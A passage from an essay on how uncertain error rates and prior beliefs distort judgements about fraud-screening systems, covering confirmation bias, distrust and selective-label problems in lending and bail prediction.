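Edwards and colleagues observe that researchers rarely know a test's error rates with certainty. They usually estimate them from a validation study, which compares the test's results with the truth for a sample of people. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, mainly because of the one wrong result among the 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

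Even a much larger validation sample may be too small when the base rate is low. In April 2020 a research team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 were positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, the team reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, but 401 samples were too few to confidently rule out a wrongful-flag rate close to 1.5%. A rate of 1.5% would produce all 50 positives even if nobody had been infected. Without the team's adjustment, Gelman and Carpenter got a range from 0% to 1.8%.

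Fraud is often rare too, so an agency would need a precise, current figure for w before it could learn much about claimants from its flag count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the language model GPT-5.4, which classified pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 test pairs, it recognised 87% of the similar ones and wrongly called 3.2% of the others similar. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on a set of 65,704 pairs, and they acknowledge that this assumes the rates are the same throughout.

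That assumption can fail if a screening system worked when its developers validated it but broke afterwards. An estimate based on the old error rates then mistakes the effects of the fault for fraud, which is how the suspicious operator gets his 39%. He would need a new audit of honest and dishonest cases to find the current error rates.

### The same mistake in a trusting operator

In the reverse case, suppose that 40% of claimants cheat and that the system flags only 5% of cheats and 2% of honest people. Out of 1,000 claimants, it flags 20 cheats and 12 honest people, and it passes 380 cheats. An operator who assumes that only 1% of claimants cheat would expect about 28 flags from a sound system and 20 from this faulty one. He sees 32 and concludes that the odds are about 14 to 1 that the system is sound.

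He reasons the same way as the suspicious operator and reaches an equally strong false conclusion, though he needs 1,000 cases rather than 40. Because he assumes so few people cheat, the detection rate has little effect on the number of flags he expects. His error loses the agency money to 380 people it should have stopped, while the suspicious operator's error harms honest claimants.

### Why agreement can be evidence

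It is often reasonable to trust a source more because it agrees with what one already believes. If a stranger's thermometer reads 20 degrees in a comfortable room, that is a modest reason to think it works. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) builds an economic model on this principle. In the model, a reader does not know whether a newspaper is an excellent one, which is always right, or an ordinary one, which sometimes errs. A reader who is fairly sure of the truth should therefore think less of a newspaper that contradicts her.

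Suppose a reader is 80% sure of some claim, thinks a paper is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary, and knows that ordinary papers are right 70% of the time. If the paper supports the claim, her confidence that it is excellent should rise from 50% to 56%. If the paper contradicts it, her confidence should fall to 34%. Gentzkow and Shapiro also cite psychological research that fits this pattern, including a 1993 study by Koehler in which scientists rated experiments more highly when the results matched their own views. They note that such findings are often taken as a sign of bias but are equally consistent with sound reasoning about quality.

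In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has a reason to slant its reports towards what readers already believe, even if readers want only the truth. It slants less when readers are more likely to learn the truth afterwards, and it reports honestly if they are certain to learn it. A company that sells screening software to a suspicious agency could be similarly tempted. If the agency cannot check individual flags and judges the software by whether it finds the expected amount of fraud, a system that flags too few people may be harder to sell than one that flags too many. However, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied news and offer no evidence about software vendors.

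*Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives a general formula for someone who has been told how a source works but does not fully believe the explanation. She also considers an alternative account, and after each signal she shifts her trust towards whichever account made that signal more probable. Her prior beliefs about the world affect how probable the signal seems under each account, so two people with different priors can see the same signal and shift their trust in opposite directions.

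The formula also applies to a less dogmatic version of the suspicious operator, who gives an 80% chance to a base rate of 40% and a 20% chance to a base rate of 5%. As before, he starts with even odds on the system. He therefore has four possibilities, and 13 flags in 40 cases change their probabilities as follows.

| Base rate | System | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
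| 40% | Sound | 40% | 75% |
| 40% | Faulty | 40% | 6% |
| 5% | Sound | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | Faulty (the truth) | 10% | 19% |

He has correctly used Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to raise his confidence in the system from 50% to 75%. His belief about claimants has hardly moved, from 80% to 81%. The flags have nearly ruled out two of the possibilities, but a sound system with many cheats and a faulty system with few would produce almost the same number of flags. The odds between those two were 4 to 1 before he saw any flags and have barely changed. His increased confidence in the software therefore comes mostly from what he already believed about claimants.

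He would need about 27,000 cases of the same kind before he could expect the count alone to favour the truth by 20 to 1. If a sound system caught 78.25% of cheats instead of 80%, the two expected flag rates would be identical and no number of cases would be enough.

Noor and Yang prove that limited trust can also produce a form of confirmation bias, in which people with strong opinions become, on average, even more sure of them. Their result covers a person who doubts an accurate source. In one of their examples, a student is so confident in her research that she discounts an adviser's criticism, although the adviser has been truthful about her own accuracy. The suspicious operator trusts an inaccurate source, so the theorem does not apply to him directly, but he and the student both judge a source by what they already believe.

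### Counting the same flags twice

Both versions of the suspicious operator held their beliefs about claimants before they saw any flags, and used the flags once, so neither reasoned in the circle that Knowles and colleagues describe. They are wrong because they started with a poor estimate of the base rate. Whether it was reasonable for them to keep that estimate is a separate question.

If a system flags about a third of claimants, its operators might infer that about 40% of claimants cheat. They might then conclude that the system is sound, because a sound system should flag about a third of claimants when 40% cheat. This reasoning is circular, since they had already assumed the system was accurate when they inferred the 40%.

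An operator might start by giving equal chances to base rates of cheating of 40% and 5%, and to the system being sound or faulty. If she weighs all four combinations together, 13 flags in 40 cases leave her 48% confident that the system is sound, barely changed from the 50% she started with. If she instead takes the flags at face value, becomes convinced that 40% of claimants cheat, and then uses that belief to judge the system, she ends up 92% confident, but only because she has used the same 13 flags twice.

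Circular reasoning can also mislead an operator who starts out thinking that claimants are probably honest. Suppose she gives a base rate of 40% only one chance in ten. Weighing the possibilities together would leave her 10% confident in the system, but the circular argument would again bring her to 92%, because its first step replaces whatever she believed about claimants. Distrust can mislead an operator who never reasons in a circle, so the two mistakes are separate, but the 2022 paper treats them as one. A reliable estimate of the base rate would help the distrustful operator, but the circular reasoner would need to stop treating the system's output as a measurement of fraud.

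In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng describe a related mistake that works in the other order, which they call pre-screening. A pre-screener first uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses the same statements again to form a view of the world. Suppose one operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the base rate is 40%, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. After 13 flags in 40 cases, correct updating would leave them at 81% and 21%, but pre-screening would leave them at 92% and 8%. The same flags would make them disagree more about the base rate, and they would also form different views of the system. Hsiaw and Cheng suggest that pre-screening explains why people who disagree about climate change or medicine so often disagree about which experts to believe.

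An operator can make a similar mistake even if she uses each month's flags only once. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the system is sound and 80% confident that many claimants cheat, like the less dogmatic suspicious operator, and revises both figures every month. If she sees 13 flags in 40 cases each month, after three months she is 98% confident in the system, whereas correct updating would have left her at 80%. She goes wrong because she stores the two figures separately. Her belief that many claimants cheat now depends heavily on the system being sound, but she has no record of that connection, so each month she uses one figure to support the other as though they were independent.

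Computer simulations of a similar procedure have produced inaccurate and polarised beliefs. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, studied a model by Olsson in which agents trust a source more when its reports match their current beliefs. Earlier work by the group had found that when the source was right more often than not, isolated agents who revised their trust in this way ended up with less accurate beliefs than agents who never revised it. In the new simulations, networks of 50 agents sometimes split into camps with opposite beliefs. Agents who were sure of the wrong answer came to regard a source that disagreed with them as so unreliable that they counted its reports as evidence for their own view. The agents had no stake in the answer, so evidence against a belief can be counted in its favour even when no one has a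 motive to defend it.

The agents did better when they started with the true base rate, gaining a small advantage over agents with fixed trust, but both still made large errors under many conditions. von Sydow and colleagues contrast this with judging a source by outcomes, as when a doctor compares pregnancy tests with later births. That method breaks the loop between belief and trust, but it works only for someone who eventually learns the truth about each case.

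## Whether it is irrational to explain away signs of error

An appeal gives an operator a chance to learn whether a particular flag was right, but whoever judges the appeal already has a view of claimants. Suppose the system that misreads a form flags a woman who filled it in truthfully, and she writes to say the software has made a mistake. The suspicious operator, who believes 40% of claimants cheat and the system is sound, puts her letter aside because he thinks people who lie to get a benefit will also lie to keep it.

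He is wrong to dismiss her letter, which is true, but it is harder to say whether he has reasoned badly. His beliefs imply that about 96% of the people the system flags are cheats. Suppose he knows that 60% of wrongly flagged people appeal, compared with 30% of cheats. Her letter should then lower his estimate of the chance that she cheated only from 96% to 93%, so he can dismiss it without making a mistake in his arithmetic. In fact the system is faulty and only 5% of claimants cheat, so about 93% of the people who appeal are honest.

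### The case for discounting the letter

The blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of reasoning in the Slate Star Codex post *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*. If a friend in Berkeley, California, tells him that a coyote walked past her house, he believes her, because coyotes live in the hills nearby. If she reports a polar bear, he assumes that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. He treats the two reports differently only because of what he already believed. Alexander thinks this is correct, provided that he also becomes slightly less sure that no polar bears are loose in Berkeley.

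The operator leaves out that last step. A fall from 96% to 93% makes no difference to one case, but such falls should add up. A reader posting as "phi" objected in a comment on Alexander's post that someone who sets aside contrary reports one at a time can keep a false belief even after seeing enough evidence to refute it.

Appeals can help distinguish a sound system from a faulty one even when the number of flags cannot. If the system is sound and 40% of claimants cheat, about 31% of flagged people should appeal. If it is faulty and 5% cheat, about 56% should. The less dogmatic operator gave an 80% chance to a base rate of 40% and was 75% confident in the system after it flagged 13 people out of 40. If 7 of those 13 people appeal, that number alone should lower his confidence to 44%, whether or not he believes their letters.

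That result depends on honest people appealing more often than cheats. An operator who thinks that cheats appeal just as readily, because they lose nothing by sending a letter, will learn nothing from the number of appeals. His conclusions therefore depend equally on his beliefs about who cheats and who appeals.

### Something else to blame

Philosophers of science call a linking assumption of this kind an auxiliary hypothesis. It connects a central belief to what someone should observe, so when the observation doesn't match, people can reject the auxiliary hypothesis and keep the central belief. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives two examples from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, so in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier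 also proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and he died convinced that it existed, although it does not.

Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Strevens to show how much of the blame each belief should take. Call the central belief h and the auxiliary hypothesis a, and suppose that an observation d rules out their both being true. Then:

> P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

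Suppose the woman encloses a bank statement that clears her. The operator can go on believing that she cheated (h) only if he gives up the assumption that the statement is genuine (a). Say he was 96% sure that she cheated before he saw it. If he thinks one cheat in ten would send a forgery, P(a | h) is 90% and his estimate should fall to 71%. If he thinks half of all cheats would, it should fall only to 92%. Under the formula, a strong belief can survive much contrary evidence, but the evidence always weakens it somewhat.

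It also assumes that the alternative explanation makes the evidence almost certain. Gershman argues that people's everyday theories tend to meet this condition, because people consider few explanations and expect causes to produce their effects reliably. For the operator, this means that every forged statement would pass as real. If only one forgery in five would pass, his estimate should fall from 96% to 32%. To keep his belief, he needs a reason to think that claimants would fake this statement and do it well, rather than a vague suspicion that they can fake things.

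Some experimental evidence suggests that people do discount news as this account predicts. Gershman describes a game in which players looked for gold in two mines. Some knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Players who knew of the tycoon learned more from finding rocks, which he could not have planted, than players who knew of the bandit did. But across the experiment, players also gave extra weight to good outcomes, which their beliefs about interference do not explain. Gershman says it is unresolved whether people are rational in this way, but he argues that stubbornness alone does not prove them irrational.

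### Choosing agreeable sources

Another defence concerns which evidence to look for. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, imagine someone who wants to know whether energy prices will rise and can choose among newspapers with different slants. In their model, she is most likely to reach the right answer by reading a newspaper that leans towards what she already thinks, and the surer she is, the further it should lean. If she always chooses this way, her risk of error shrinks exponentially with the number of reports she reads, and she needs to remember only the latest one.

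The model rests on strong assumptions. There are only two hypotheses, each source gives one of two answers, and the reader can choose any degree of slant. The sources must also be incompatible in a sense taken from quantum theory, so the order in which she reads two newspapers would affect her final beliefs. Each source must offer a signal of the truth mixed with unbiased noise, and Brody and colleagues warn that the preference could do harm if a source set out to deceive. They compare their reader with someone who has only one weak source, so part of her advantage comes from having a choice.

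None of this justifies the operator in explaining away signs of error. A classifier that keeps misreading the same form is not producing unbiased noise. The reader in the model also accepts whatever answer she gets. If she is 90% sure of something and her chosen source contradicts her, the model's equations imply that she ends up less than 10% sure, because unwelcome news from a newspaper that leans her way is strong evidence. The operator would be doing the same if he sent the case to his most suspicious investigator and changed his mind if the investigator cleared the person.

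### Confirmation bias

Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" when people seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour their existing beliefs. The term usually refers to something people do unwittingly, according to Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), so it does not cover a prosecutor who deliberately builds a one-sided case. People are biased in this way both when protecting beliefs they care about and when they have no stake in the answer.

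The operator's reasoning closely fits a habit that Nickerson describes, in which people ask how well the evidence fits their belief but forget to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the belief were false. A cheat may write to deny cheating, but in this example an honest person is twice as likely to write. The letter is therefore mild evidence that the woman is honest, yet the operator can see it as one more thing that cheats do.

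People also choose tests that their belief is bound to pass. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, participants had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guessed that the rule was successive even numbers and tested this by proposing more of them. If the real rule was any three increasing numbers, every test got a "yes" and the wrong guess survived. An operator who responds to the woman's letter by ordering a search of her old claims for irregularities does much the same. The search may turn up something against her, but it cannot show that the software misread her form.

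People can give unequal weight to good and bad news without being biased. *Conservative Updating* (2021) separates people who react too little to all news from those who resist only unwelcome news, and reserves the term "confirmation bias" for the second tendency. A confession deserves more weight than a denial because honest people rarely confess to fraud, while cheats often deny it, even though an operator who believes confessions and doubts denials may seem biased by that standard.

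Under a stricter test, the operator's estimate before he knows whether the woman will appeal must equal the average of his two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is. With the figures above, he should be 93% sure that she cheated if she appeals, so he must be about 98% sure if she does not. An operator who takes an appeal as a further lie and silence as an admission becomes surer of her guilt either way, which no prior belief can make consistent with Bayes' rule.

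A famous experiment seemed to show people reasoning this way. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality, but Gershman cites later work by Jern and colleagues showing that a rational reader could respond this way if she expected researchers to slant their findings.

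In Noor and Yang's model, the same mixed evidence can strengthen two opposite beliefs only if the two people also disagree about how the source goes wrong. Suppose the two officials who disagreed about 3,000 flags hear that one appeal succeeded and another failed. He could become more suspicious and she more trusting if he thinks appeal panels are lenient and she thinks they are harsh. Each would then need some evidence about the panels.

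Oeberst and Imhoff (2023) propose in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* that many biases have the same two parts, a prior belief and a tendency to process information in its favour. They trace 17 named biases to six basic beliefs. One is that people's attributes, rather than their circumstances, shape what happens to them. Someone with that belief will blame a missing document on a claimant's character before considering that she might have been in hospital. Knowles and colleagues describe an automated message in Indiana that blamed claimants for losing their welfare, giving the reason as "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility".

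According to Oeberst and Imhoff, people can protect a belief at every stage, from noticing information to remembering it, by ignoring contrary information, discrediting it or reframing it. They propose this account for discussion and accept that other factors may contribute. The account explains why an operator with no grudge against claimants might still dismiss the letter. But it cannot show that he was wrong to dismiss it, because someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly also starts from a prior belief and reads new evidence in its light.

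### How distrust protects itself

D'Cruz, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had already written about distrust between people. D'Cruz's account of its dangers in *Trust and Distrust* draws on several other philosophers and can be put in steps.

1. Distrusting someone is different from lacking trust in them. A person with no evidence either way can wait and see, but to distrust someone is to think badly of them.
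2. Distrust changes how people interpret what others do. Trudy Govier observes that even good behaviour then looks misleading. Karen Jones gives the example of young black men in the United States whom police stop although they are doing nothing at all.
3. Once favourable evidence no longer counts as favourable, distrust perpetuates itself, because experience cannot correct it.
4. Distrust can also confirm itself by changing the people it is aimed at. Someone who can do nothing to prove herself has less reason to be trustworthy and fewer chances to show that she is.

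If the woman sends a short letter, the operator may take it for a bare denial, but if she sends every document she has, he may think she is trying too hard. D'Cruz points out that deliberate efforts to look trustworthy can backfire even for honest people, because confidence tricksters make the same efforts.

A follower of Bayes could accept the second step, since Alexander also interprets his friend's report in light of what he expects. Distrust becomes irrational at the third step, because Bayes' rule requires the operator's belief to weaken a little. D'Cruz supports these steps with philosophers' observations and examples, but does not measure how often people's distrust becomes this rigid. The fourth step concerns a different danger. If claimants whom the agency has treated as liars stop being candid with it, the operator's low opinion of them may become more accurate. His reasoning could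 then be faultless, even though his own conduct helped make that opinion accurate.

D'Cruz also takes from Jones the idea that distrust can outlast the belief behind it. People may sincerely accept that someone is trustworthy and still feel too anxious to rely on them. An operator might agree that the bank statement is genuine but hold up the payment anyway. Better evidence would not help him, since he already believes the statement is genuine.

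Misjudging a person's honesty also differs morally from misjudging most other things about her. Following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, D'Cruz notes that someone who discovers he has wrongly distrusted a person owes her an apology, which he would not normally owe for a mistake about how reliable she was. So the operator may owe the woman an apology even if he weighed her letter perfectly. But this does not mean he should have believed it. The rule for setting a threshold already accounts for the harm of a wrongful flag. If he thinks that harm is twenty times as bad as a missed case, he should not treat her as a cheat unless he is more than 95% sure, and he is only 93% sure.

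### Where the operator goes wrong

On all these accounts, the operator may give the letter less weight than a trusting colleague would, but he must give it some. The accounts differ over what has gone wrong when he ends up confident and mistaken. He may have revised his beliefs badly, started from an unjustified belief, or failed to look for evidence that could have corrected him.

Bayes' rule does not settle where a belief should start, so the Bayesian defence depends on how well founded the operator's original 40% was. The Slate Star Codex post acknowledges this with the example of an opponent of vaccines who has somehow become very sure of something false and also gives too little weight to new evidence. Alexander is certain about polar bears because he knows a great deal about where they live, and none of that knowledge came from his friend. The operator needs a source for his 40% that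 is equally independent of the system he is judging, because if he got it from earlier flags, he is counting them twice.

Past appeals may be no better as a source because, as von Sydow and colleagues point out, observed outcomes can be open to doubt. If the agency rejected 90% of appeals, and the officials responsible all believed that claimants cheat, the record mostly reflects that belief, even though it looks like evidence of lying.

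The most serious criticism of the operator is that he failed to check, because it holds even if he is right about claimants in general. Suppose that stopping an honest person's benefit does £1,000 worth of harm, and that a £20 enquiry to the woman's bank would settle her case. By his own figures there is a 7% chance that she is honest, so the expected harm of dismissing her letter is about £70, which is more than the enquiry would cost. He should make the enquiry unless he is more than 98% sure that she cheated. If he counts only the agency's money, the enquiry will seem wasteful to him, but then his mistake is to ignore the woman's losses.

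Checking can also settle disputes that argument cannot. Gershman describes a disagreement in the 1920s between two laboratories bombarding materials with radiation. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, which would have meant that the materials were giving off charged particles, but Rutherford's assistants saw none. Each side could have gone on blaming the other's observers, but Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when there could not have been any particles. Similarly, Le Verrier proposed two planets to explain away two awkward observations, and a telescope confirmed only one of them.

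### When suspicion is justified

Sometimes people are right to be suspicious. Govier's list of conduct that warrants distrust, which D'Cruz quotes, includes lying, breaking promises and trying to manipulate others. Philosophers have also defended distrust as a form of protection. D'Cruz cites Russell Hardin's view that political liberalism began with distrust of government, and Meena Krishnamurthy's argument that Martin Luther King was right to distrust white moderates, whom he expected to stay passive. *Skepticism* similarly argues that people living under oppression may need distrust to survive, even though it does not help them to flourish.

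These arguments defend the distrust that people with little power feel towards those with more. They do not apply easily to a benefits agency, which can demand bank statements and whose mistakes mostly harm claimants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust separates the question of when oppressed people are right to distrust from the question of how privileged people can overcome misplaced distrust of the oppressed.

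An agency can still have good grounds for expecting fraud, but it needs evidence about the whole population it screens, not just a few shocking cases. D'Cruz, again following Jones, warns that distrust easily spreads from one vivid example to an entire group. The agency would need to investigate a random sample of claimants, whether or not the system had flagged them, and keep the scores from its investigators until they had reached their verdicts. The investigators would also have to separate deliberate fraud from honest error, which Amsterdam's label did not do. If they found 160 cheats in a sample of 400, the suspicious operator's estimate of 40% would be well founded, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If they found only 20, or 5%, he would have to abandon that estimate.

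That would justify his opinion of claimants in general. To justify discounting appeals as heavily as he does, he would also need evidence that the system was still sound and that cheats appeal often enough to account for most of the letters. If he had all this evidence, he could expect about 103 of every 1,000 claimants to appeal against a flag, and about 7 of those 103 to be telling the truth.

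## Why mistakes about rejected people rarely come to light

An agency can investigate a random sample of claimants because each has either cheated or not by the time the investigator calls. A bank that refuses a loan cannot find out later whether it was right about the applicant, because she never gets the money and so never repays it or defaults on it.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem "selective labels" because the data contain the true outcome only for people who received a certain decision. A lender's decisions fall into four groups.

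| | Lender accepts | Lender rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would repay | Correct pass: the lender sees the repayment | Wrongful flag: the repayment never happens |
| Applicant would default | Missed case: the lender sees the default | Correct flag: the default never happens |

The lender eventually learns of every missed case, because each one costs it money. It learns of none of its wrongful flags.

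### A good record built on wrong rejections

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The lender accepts 700 of them, and 660 repay while 40 default. It can truthfully report that 94% of its loans were repaid. But of the 300 people it rejected, only 60 would have defaulted, so the other 240 rejections, or 80%, were mistakes. The lender was right in 72% of its 1,000 decisions, and would have been right in 90% if it had lent to everyone.

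The policy may still make business sense if defaults are costly enough, but the lender cannot tell how many good applicants it is turning away. Its books record that 66% of applicants borrowed and repaid and that 4% borrowed and defaulted. Those are two independent facts, one more than a flag rate alone provides, but still one too few to determine the three unknown rates. Anywhere from none to all of the 300 rejected people might have defaulted, so the base rate could be anywhere from 4% to 34%, and the share of rejections that were wrongful anywhere from zero to 100%. Another 10,000 applications in the same proportions would leave both ranges just as wide.

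*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden and outcomes that occur only if a person is accepted. Benefit fraud is the first kind, because a rejected claimant was either honest or not, and an investigator could still find out which. A rejected borrower has no loan to repay, so loan default is the second kind.

What happens after a flag also determines which errors stay hidden. *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback* describes an experiment modelled on passenger screening, where the screener gets feedback only about people she decides to search. She learns about her wrongful flags but not her missed cases, which is the reverse of the lender's position. Amsterdam's welfare model put the city in the screener's position, because an investigator looked into each flagged application. An agency that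 stops payments without investigating is closer to the lender's position.

### What people learn from one-sided feedback

People who judge others without software also tend to hear only about those they accept. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested whether this makes them too suspicious. They used a trust game in which a player can keep a sum of money or hand it to a stranger. If the player hands it over, the sum grows, and the stranger either shares it equally or keeps it all. According to Jeremy Dean's summary of the study, *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants started with €7.50, which would grow to €30. They watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one. One group always learned whether the stranger was trustworthy, a second learned this only about strangers they had trusted, and a third learned nothing.

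Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share the money, but 80% did. Those with full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and ended up trusting 70% of the time. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later account by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that the other two groups did not realise they had been too sceptical. It also says that the bias vanished under full feedback. The abstract of the 2010 paper reports only a reduction, which fits better with an estimate that was still nine points too low.

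Missing information cannot fully explain why the second group stayed so pessimistic. Suppose one of its members trusted 29 of the 56 strangers, and 23 of them shared the money. If she took those 29 as typical, she would estimate trustworthiness at about 80%, which is correct. If she assumed that all 27 strangers she turned down would have kept the money, her estimate would be 23 out of 56, or 41%. She had enough evidence to correct her opinion, as long as she did not count her rejections as evidence against the people she rejected.

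A rival explanation is that people underestimate how trustworthy others are because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced distrust. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* reports that Fetchenhauer and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible: caution explains why the tendency exists, and lopsided feedback explains why it persists. Fetchenhauer and Dunning also found that participants were just as pessimistic when they could earn money for accurate estimates, so the pessimism was probably not deliberate exaggeration.

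Studies have repeatedly found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reports two earlier studies in which participants expected 45% and 59% of their partners to return money, while 79% and 90% did. Fetchenhauer and colleagues also ran the game in 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, and every seminar underestimated trustworthiness by at least 15%. These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about a base rate and stay wrong. But sharing a windfall in a game is very different from filling in a benefit claim honestly, so the results don't show whether officials overestimate fraud.

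Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, studied how people learn where to set a threshold for accepting cases. Participants weighed several cues about each case, as an employer might with job applicants, and accepted or rejected it. Some got feedback after every decision, and others only when they accepted. The researchers also set the share of cases that deserved acceptance at 20%, 50% or 80%.

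When half or more of the cases deserved acceptance, participants with one-sided feedback accepted fewer of them than participants with full feedback. When only a fifth deserved it, both groups eventually accepted about the same share, though the group with one-sided feedback took longer to reach it. Stewart and colleagues partly confirmed an earlier proposal by Elwin and colleagues that people who hear nothing about a rejection assume it was correct. Their simulations also suggested that people were overconfident about cases whose outcomes they didn't see.

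However, full feedback gave only a small advantage in overall performance after 300 practice decisions. An operator who sees thousands of outcomes might perform reasonably well overall and still be somewhat too strict.

### How poor judgement earns a good reputation

A lender or employer can become confident in a method that barely works. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarises their 1978 formal model of how this happens. People check their judgement against outcomes, but they usually see outcomes only for those they accepted. Whether those outcomes are good depends on several things besides the quality of the judgement.

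How many of an employer's hires succeed depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of applicants who would do well in the job. If 80 out of 100 applicants would do well, an employer who hires ten of them at random can expect eight to succeed. She may well conclude that she is good at judging applicants.

A test also looks better when the employer accepts a smaller share of applicants, known as the selection ratio. Suppose half of all applicants would succeed, and her test has a correlation of only 0.2 with performance. If test scores and performance both follow normal curves, 64% of her recruits will succeed when she hires the top-scoring tenth, compared with 52% when she hires the top nine tenths. The test is equally weak in both cases, and in the first, 48% of the people she turned away would also have succeeded.

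The decision can also affect the outcome. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can really tell. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but he would risk losing tips. A lender has a similar dilemma, because it can learn about the people it rejects only by lending to some of them.

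In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school took applicants it had initially rejected, and their interviews had been a large part of the reason for rejecting them. This gave the school evidence about its rejections without having planned an experiment. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) recounts how DeVaul and colleagues followed up these students and those the school had initially accepted. By the end of medical training and one further year, the two groups showed no meaningful differences in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

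If the legislature had not intervened, the school would have seen its chosen students qualify and could have credited the interviews. The case has limits. Fifty students are too few to rule out a modest difference, and receiving the same teaching may have evened out some initial differences. The interviewers were also judging promise rather than honesty.

Dana and colleagues showed that interviewers can feel well informed even when the answers are meaningless. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University interview fellow students and predict their grades for a term. In one version, the interviewee spent the second half of the interview answering yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. These interviewers rated the information they got as highly as those who received truthful answers did. Across all the versions, the correlation between predicted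 and actual grades was 0.31 after an interview, compared with 0.61 when the same participants used only background information and past grades to predict the grades of someone they had not met. The interviewers' confidence came from the conversation itself, before any outcome could have supported it.

### What software can learn from the same records

None of these experiments tested developers or software. A developer has advantages over an interviewer, such as complete records of everyone accepted and time to analyse them, but she also can't see how rejected people would have turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair an algorithm is for everyone who applies.

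Medicine has had this problem for decades. Doctors tend to order a definitive test only for patients who seem likely to be ill, so nobody finds out whether the others have the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on the resulting error, called verification bias, to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. It also cites a 2023 study by Corbin and colleagues, which showed that checking a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort estimates of its performance.

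Bail records pose a further problem because missing outcomes look like good ones. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania to train models that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, because they were in jail. A model trained on these records without correction would treat the defendants whom judges thought riskiest as the most reliable.

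Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling these defendants and others whose detention had determined the outcome.

| Treatment of detained defendants | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded appearance | They would all have come to court if released |
| Record a failure to appear | None of them would have come |
| Leave them out | Judges detained people more or less at random |
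| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The data include everything that influenced the judge |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Similarity in the data means similarity in behaviour |

No one can check these assumptions against the records. Yet switching from one way of handling detained defendants to another changed the models' predictions more than switching between three types of model did. When detained defendants were left out, reweighting the rest to correct for this barely changed the predictions. All the models predicted poorly. Even for released defendants, whose outcomes were known, they scored about 11 on a scale where zero is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

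The second treatment assumes that every past detention was justified, which builds distrust of defendants into the data. Steging and Zbiegień point out that a defendant cannot challenge an invented failure to appear, because she cannot show what she would have done if a judge had released her. They suggest that developers could use the first two treatments as lower and upper bounds to see how far a model's results depend on the unknown outcomes.

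A judge may release one of two defendants with identical records because his employer came to court to vouch for him. If the data don't include the employer's support, the released man's behavior is poor evidence of what the detained man would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers may have known things that the data leave out, researchers can in general obtain only a range for how well an algorithm performs. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the recorded information accounts for who was released, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

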